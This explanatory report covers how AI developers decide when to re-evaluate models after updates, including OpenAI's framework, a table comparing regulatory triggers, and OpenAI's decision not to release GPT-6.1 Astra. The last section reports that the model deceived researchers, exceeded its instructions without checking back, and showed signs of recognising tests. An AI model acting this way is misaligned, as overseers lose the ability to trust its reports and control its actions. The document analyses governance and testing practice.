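Some early company policies based the timing of new tests on the amount of training. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. A developer can tell from its training records when a test is due, without running the model, but those records don't show whether the model has become less safe.

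OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) requires the models it covers to be evaluated before deployment. OpenAI designed it to meet the baseline requirements of the EU code and a similar law in California. It covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on each model and sets scores in advance that indicate when the model may have reached a higher tier of risk. It also uses expert testing and other evidence, and considers all the evidence together when making the final decision. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

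Under the framework, OpenAI treats the abilities found in a one-off test as a minimum, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. After an update, an assessor can check which of those conditions the change has affected.

The main thresholds concern what the model can do, which OpenAI determines by running it. The tiers for behaviour are less settled than those for capabilities such as cyberattacks. Deception comes under "loss of control", where OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except for those on self-improvement.

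| Rule | What prompts a new assessment | Threshold | Inspection or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | No number | Both, with weights as a last resort |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | A material change to the model, its use or the evidence | At least every six months for the most capable models | Mostly runs |
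| FDA change control plan | A change outside the authorised plan | Set in each plan | Mostly runs |
| OpenAI's framework | Deployment of a covered model | Risk tiers | Mostly runs |

These frameworks are changing quickly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI was revising its older Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI is also moving some checks earlier, to before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places alignment testing at the point when staff start using a model internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results.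 OpenAI acknowledges there that such documentation is hard to make as rigorous as that for aviation or nuclear power.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the new version because of the results of pre-release tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

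GPT-6 Astra's successor was expected to be more capable, and a model that works for longer without help has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. Evidence of progress on tasks therefore gave little reason to be confident that this behaviour would be no worse. Someone reasoning from the old version would have expected it to be no worse, because Astra had passed OpenAI's release process only weeks before and its successor came from the same company and had a closely related name.

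The tests that mattered involved running the model. Gangwar writes that it failed to follow instructions in internal testing and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Neither account gives failure rates for the two versions, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor, or by how much. OpenAI described its decision in terms of a standard the model had to meet, and a new version can miss such a standard without being worse than the last one.

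The case also doesn't show how many harmful updates such tests would miss. OpenAI had added a related warning about the version it did release, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It said that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh that absence against the remaining failures, the signs that the model could recognise tests and the limits of its monitoring.
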